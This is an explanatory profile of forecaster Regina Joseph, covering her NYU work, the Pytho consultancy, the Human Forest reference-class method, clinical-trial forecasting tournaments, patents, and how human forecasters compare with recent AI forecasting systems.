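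SOIF calls the Dutch contest "the world's first cross-agency forecasting tournament". No independent source confirms this, and the American prediction market is an earlier example of cross-agency forecasting. The market served the whole U.S. intelligence community, which has well over a dozen agencies, and was already running during the Good Judgment Project, years before the Dutch launch. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* covers crowd forecasting there from 2010 to 2020.

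The Good Judgment Project ran prediction markets inside its own tournament and treated them as another way of collecting forecasts. This weakens a possible objection that a market is not a tournament because people trade contracts instead of stating probabilities. Joseph's claim might still be true if narrowed to the first such contest across a country's civilian ministries, or simply the first in the Netherlands. Even those versions would need evidence from someone other than her.

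### New York University

While running Sibylink, Joseph taught at NYU's Center for Global Affairs. The biographical note on her 2015 article settles the disagreement about dates in SOIF's favour. It describes her as a current member of the faculty who "will be launching a Futures Lab in Fall 2015", so her post cannot have ended before 2014, although she may have started by then. SOIF says she taught on the center's master's programme and launched the lab as its Futures Fellow. NECE calls her an adjunct professor, which usually means a part-time teacher and is compatible with SOIF's "member of the faculty".

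At NYU she developed what SOIF calls the school's first courses in cognitive computing for people who were not computer scientists. "Cognitive computing" was IBM's preferred term for software that interprets ordinary language and draws conclusions from large collections of text. The best-known example was Watson, which won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. By 2015 IBM was using the Watson name mainly to sell a set of online services, which made it practical for a class of international-relations students, although SOIF calls it a supercomputer.

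SOIF also credits Joseph with using Watson to deliver "the first cognitive computing applications around matters of geopolitics and security", but names no application or client. Because "cognitive computing" was closely tied to IBM's marketing, the claim may mean only that she was the first to use Watson for this purpose. The courses fit the concern in her ISN article that analysts had more public information than they could read and no widely available tool to help them. They also gave her practical experience of combining human and machine judgment, the subject of her later research.

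## What has she built at Pytho, and what does she do now?

Joseph did most of her later research with Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist who had been on the same Good Judgment Project team. They founded Pytho in 2016, according to his IE University faculty profile. NECE says "since 2014" for Pytho and Sibylink together, but that is probably too early for Pytho, because Atanasov was a postdoctoral researcher on the Good Judgment Project until 2015.

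The timing suggests that they started the firm because IARPA's tournament had ended and they both knew its methods firsthand. By late 2016 they were also teaching research methods and strategic foresight at NYU. Atanasov had a doctorate in psychology and decision processes from the University of Pennsylvania and studied crowdsourced forecasts. Joseph had run tournaments for governments, and Pytho credits her with developing the tournament software at Sibylink.

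NECE lists the clients of Pytho and Sibylink together. The US Marine Corps was probably Pytho's client, since NECE labels Pytho the American firm and Sibylink the European one. The evidence is firmer that Pytho worked on INFER, a university-run forecasting platform, because INFER announced the work.

### The least wrong forecast of 2016

Three weeks after the 2016 US presidential election, Joseph and Atanasov published a comparison of election forecasts in the Washington Post. *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016), now online at Good Authority, covered three kinds of forecast. The Huffington Post and Daily Kos used models that combined opinion polls. Hypermind ran a prediction market, and PredictWise pooled prices from several markets. Good Judgment Open and The Monkey Cage, a political-science blog at the Washington Post, asked people for probabilities and combined the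 answers statistically.

On the simple Brier score, where lower is better and a coin toss earns 0.25, every method scored worse than 0.50 on the national result. Good Judgment did best on the last day with 0.56, ahead of Hypermind with 0.61. The two also virtually tied for first place in Florida, North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania, the only states for which all the forecasters had made predictions.

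The ranking is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. Because Hillary Clinton lost, each national score is the square of the probability the forecaster gave her. Good Judgment's 0.56 corresponds to about 75% and Hypermind's 0.61 to about 78%, so the forecaster least sure of Clinton ranked first. Donald Trump also won all four states, so giving Clinton lower odds improved the state scores too. FiveThirtyEight did not supply state forecasts when the pair asked, but its final public forecast gave Clinton about 71% nationally, which would have scored 0.51 and beaten Good Judgment. The pair disclosed that they had both worked for the Good Judgment Project, the forerunner of the site they ranked first.

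Joseph and Atanasov's diagnosis of the errors is more useful. They concluded that the main fault of the Huffington Post's poll-based model was overconfidence. A model that simply favoured Democrats should have done badly in every state Clinton lost, but this one was the best of all in Arizona and Iowa, both of which Trump won. They also warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from a few closely related results, and said they didn't know whether crowds would beat models again.

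They thought forecasters should have looked beyond the polls to comparable cases, such as the success of Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Nigel Farage in Britain. They admitted that choosing comparisons is easier in hindsight. Their list also leaves out populists who failed, so it doesn't give a base rate. Human Forest, their later method, avoids this mistake by counting every case in the chosen group.

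Joseph too had underestimated Trump's chances in her forecast, and she told The Futurists that the mistake had been a good lesson.

### How she makes a forecast

Joseph starts by wording the question, which she calls a form of "meta forecasting" because the question must still matter when the answer arrives. Even a question with a number and a date can be ambiguous. In an interview that seems to date from late 2021, she gives an example about Facebook's virtual-reality headsets. "Will Facebook sell 10 million headsets by Christmas 2021?" could refer to sales in 2021 alone or to all sales since the headset's launch.

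The 5.5 million figure for 2020 has a similar problem, because it came in reply to a question about how many headsets had sold the year before, apparently from all manufacturers. If so, Facebook's own headset sales would have needed to grow by more than the four-fifths that a direct comparison suggests.

The "base rate rule of ten" gives a rough starting point. Ten years of sales contain nine year-to-year changes. If sales had grown by at least 80% in one of those nine, the base rate would be 11%, and a second such year would double it to 22%. Joseph would then adjust the figure in small steps, asking how price had affected shops' headset sales at each earlier launch and whether sales differed by region. She gave no final probability, so the example illustrates her procedure but does not test it.

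When a team makes the forecast, she wants each member to write down an estimate before anyone speaks. Otherwise people drift towards the first number they hear or the view of the most senior person. She said she is often the only woman in the room and people form impressions of her before she speaks.

Her advice also has a statistical basis. Suppose ten people's estimates are each typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 20/√10, or about 6 points. If discussion has pushed them towards the same mistakes, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 15 points. Joseph isn't against discussion, and the Good Judgment Project's teams did better than people working alone, but she wants people to make their own estimates first.

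### How Human Forest works

Human Forest uses many people's choices of reference class to make predictions. According to the patent abstract on Justia's *Patents Assigned to Pytho, LLC*, the system guides a user in choosing a reference class for the case at hand, calculates the base rate from a database of past cases, and collects further numbers and comments from the user. It then produces a prediction from the answers of one or more users.

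In a hypothetical example, three forecasters estimate the chance that a vaccine in phase 2 will advance to phase 3, the last of the three stages of testing that usually precede approval. One compares it with earlier vaccines against respiratory viruses and finds in the database that 24 of 60, or 40%, advanced. Another chooses trials paid for by large companies and gets 50%. A third chooses vaccines that use a new technology and gets 27%. Each can then adjust their base rate for reasons the database doesn't capture. If nobody does, the simple average of their forecasts is 39%.

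The name refers to the random forest, a standard machine-learning model made of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions, such as what type of drug is being tested or who is paying for the trial, to sort past cases into small groups of similar ones. Its prediction for a new case is the share of past cases in the matching group that succeeded. Each tree learns from a different random sample of cases and features, so the trees make somewhat different errors, and averaging their predictions usually improves accuracy.

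Both methods therefore average the success rates of many overlapping groups. A random forest learns its groups from data, while a human forest relies on what the forecasters know, according to the project's entry in Grantome, a database of research grants. A person can consider facts missing from the data, such as a government's promise to buy a vaccine before the trial ends. But people can also search for the reference class that gives the answer they already believe. Pooling many people's choices limits this bias unless they all want the same answer.

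### The clinical-trial tournaments

Two National Science Foundation (NSF) awards to American University in Washington paid for the research. One, worth $291,221, ran from August 2020 to February 2022 and was for planned experiments on whether cancer treatments would advance. The other, from a programme for urgent research, was for forecasts about COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. According to Pandemic PACT's *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials*, it provided $200,000 for 2020 and 2021, with Sauleh Siddiqui as principal investigator.

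The COVID-19 project needed forecasts of both whether and when a trial would advance. Timing mattered because having a vaccine in nine months instead of eighteen would make a great difference to a government. But forecasters are often poor at adjusting their probabilities for different lengths of time. The historical data were also incomplete, because many trials in a database are still running, so the researchers used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for cases whose outcome is not yet known.

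A made-up example shows why this was necessary. Suppose a database has 100 trials, of which 10 advance in their first year. Another 40 began only a year ago, so the database has no later information about them. Of the remaining 50 trials, 10 advance in their second year.

- Counting the 40 recent trials as failures gives a two-year success rate of 20 in 100, or 20%, which is too low.
- Leaving them out gives 20 in 60, or 33%, which is too high.
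- Survival analysis takes the 90% chance of not advancing in the first year and multiplies it by the 80% chance of not advancing in the second. The result is 72%, so the success rate is 28%.

This works only if the recent trials are like the older ones. In 2020 they often weren't, because governments and companies were rushing COVID-19 vaccines through testing. Forecasters had to decide how far to move from a base rate drawn from slower trials, which made the pandemic a hard test of the method.

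The tournament was open to anyone. Participants filled in surveys, took forecasting training and then gave probabilities over several months, with regular feedback on their accuracy. Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues (2022) compared the human method with its machine counterpart in *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction*. The research plan also included hybrids of the two methods. It proposed bi-level optimization for the models, in which an inner calculation fits a model and an outer one searches for the settings that make the fitted model most accurate.

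Joseph told The Futurists that the forecasters were in three groups: superforecasters, life-science professionals, and laypeople with no experience of forecasting or biomedicine. She said the laypeople had outperformed the professionals. She was speaking before the paper came out and gave no scores, group sizes or margin, so it is best to treat her remark as her impression of the results at that point. In her favour, the cancer project's plan had already listed a comparison of experts with generalists, so she did not pick it out afterwards because it looked striking.

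If Joseph was right about the scores, the result would suggest that good base rates can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge on questions with plenty of precedents. It would not show that medical knowledge is useless. Joseph attributed the result largely to how the system presented information. Part of an expert's usual advantage is knowing roughly how often drugs of a given kind succeed, and Human Forest was designed to supply that information. The programme also trained the laypeople, so they were novices only at the start. The groups may have differed in motivation or free time as well, because the researchers could not assign medical expertise at random.

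### NEUER and the patents

An earlier Pytho product was NEUER, which SOIF describes as "a quantified structural analytic technique" that Joseph invented. Structured analytic techniques are procedures that make intelligence analysts set out their reasoning step by step. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst whose views Joseph discussed in 2015. An analyst using it lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. NEUER's name differs from Heuer's by one letter. "Quantified" suggests that her version used numbers where his mostly used judgments of consistency, and there is no published test of it.

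SOIF's biography says that a patent on NEUER was pending. This was probably the application that became US patent 10593220, on "bias-sensitive crowd-sourced analytics", granted on 17 March 2020. Patent Leaderboard's page *Pavel Atanasov* lists Atanasov and Joseph as the inventors. If the patent covers NEUER, SOIF was wrong to credit Joseph alone.

The second patent, 11550830, covers the system for choosing reference classes and calculating base rates. The pair filed the full US application in July 2020 and received the patent on 10 January 2023, though NECE dates it to 2022. The European Patent Office's *Systems and Methods for Multi-Source Reference Class Identification* (2022) shows a first US filing on 29 July 2019. It also lists a European application, published in June 2022, but no European patent.

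Both US applications therefore succeeded. (Justia also lists a cargo restraint for trucks under Pytho's name. It has different inventors and presumably belongs to an unrelated company.)

### Training for INFER and the public

INFER's *Sneak peek* (September 2022) announced a forecaster training programme that Pytho had designed. The first live course, on finding and using open-source information, was that week, for a small group of experienced and casual forecasters. INFER planned more online and live courses, with levels reached through training and practice. NECE says that Joseph developed the programme's "cognitive training system" and pilot. INFER confirmed that Pytho had done the work but did not name her.

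INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) says that a University of Maryland laboratory with Defense Department funding ran the programme for US policymakers, and that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for it. The programme had several platforms, some for people inside the government and one for the public. NECE's description of INFER as "the US government's forecasting platform" is therefore too simple. INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

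Pytho also sold training to the public under the name ARETE, from a one-hour course for $49 to a six-week "Prediction Bootcamp" for $2,988. The bootcamp had about 30 videos, weekly group sessions, a private session with Joseph and a month-long tournament of ten questions. Students learned to write down their assumptions before a decision, look for reasons a forecast might fail, and review it afterwards.

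Pytho says on its page that a single training session can improve a beginner's accuracy "by as much as 48%". It cites no study, and the figure is a maximum. The Good Judgment Project credited training with a gain of about 10%. The bootcamp's own tournament couldn't settle the matter either, because one student's scores would be too noisy to show whether the course worked. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% on ten unrelated questions should average a Brier score of 0.21, but luck alone will typically move that average by about 0.06 in either direction.

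### What people add to machine forecasts

NECE says Joseph was a co-principal investigator or senior consultant on several research programmes for IARPA and the NSF. The identifiable ones are the Good Judgment Project for IARPA and Human Forest for the NSF. She came away from them with a consistent view of hybrid forecasting. She told The Futurists that people are wrong to treat it as settled that machines will always outperform humans, and that human judgment must be measured against benchmarks to know where it adds value. She and Atanasov had already predicted in their election article that hybrids of models and crowds would become popular, since models are disciplined and easy to scale, while crowds draw on more varied information.

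Such measurements now exist, and they leave people much less of an advantage than she had in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, rested on differences too small to detect statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals were still clearly ahead of the best bots in mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that they led only narrowly in the site's spring 2026 tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a Metaculus Cup in which humans came first and second and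 an AI third. People can still be useful when AI is equally accurate, because the average of two equally good forecasters' predictions can beat both if they make different mistakes. But, as Joseph argued, that benefit also has to be measured. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested ForecastBench's entrants on prediction-market questions and found that neither the superforecasters nor any AI system reliably improved on the market price they had been given.

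Joseph does not seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 results.

### Her present role

The newest dated records of Joseph's work are the January 2023 patent and her 2023 speaker's biography for European Forum Alpbach. NECE's undated biography mentions the patent and describes both Pytho and Sibylink as active. This suggests she was still working through the two consultancies in 2023.

Her position since then is harder to establish. Atanasov became an assistant professor at IE University in Spain in 2023, and his profile lists him as Pytho's co-founder only until that year. That could mean he left the firm or it stopped trading. The last ARETE tournament advertised on Pytho's page was due to begin in October 2022. Joseph did co-found Pytho, but there is no dated confirmation that she still runs either consultancy.
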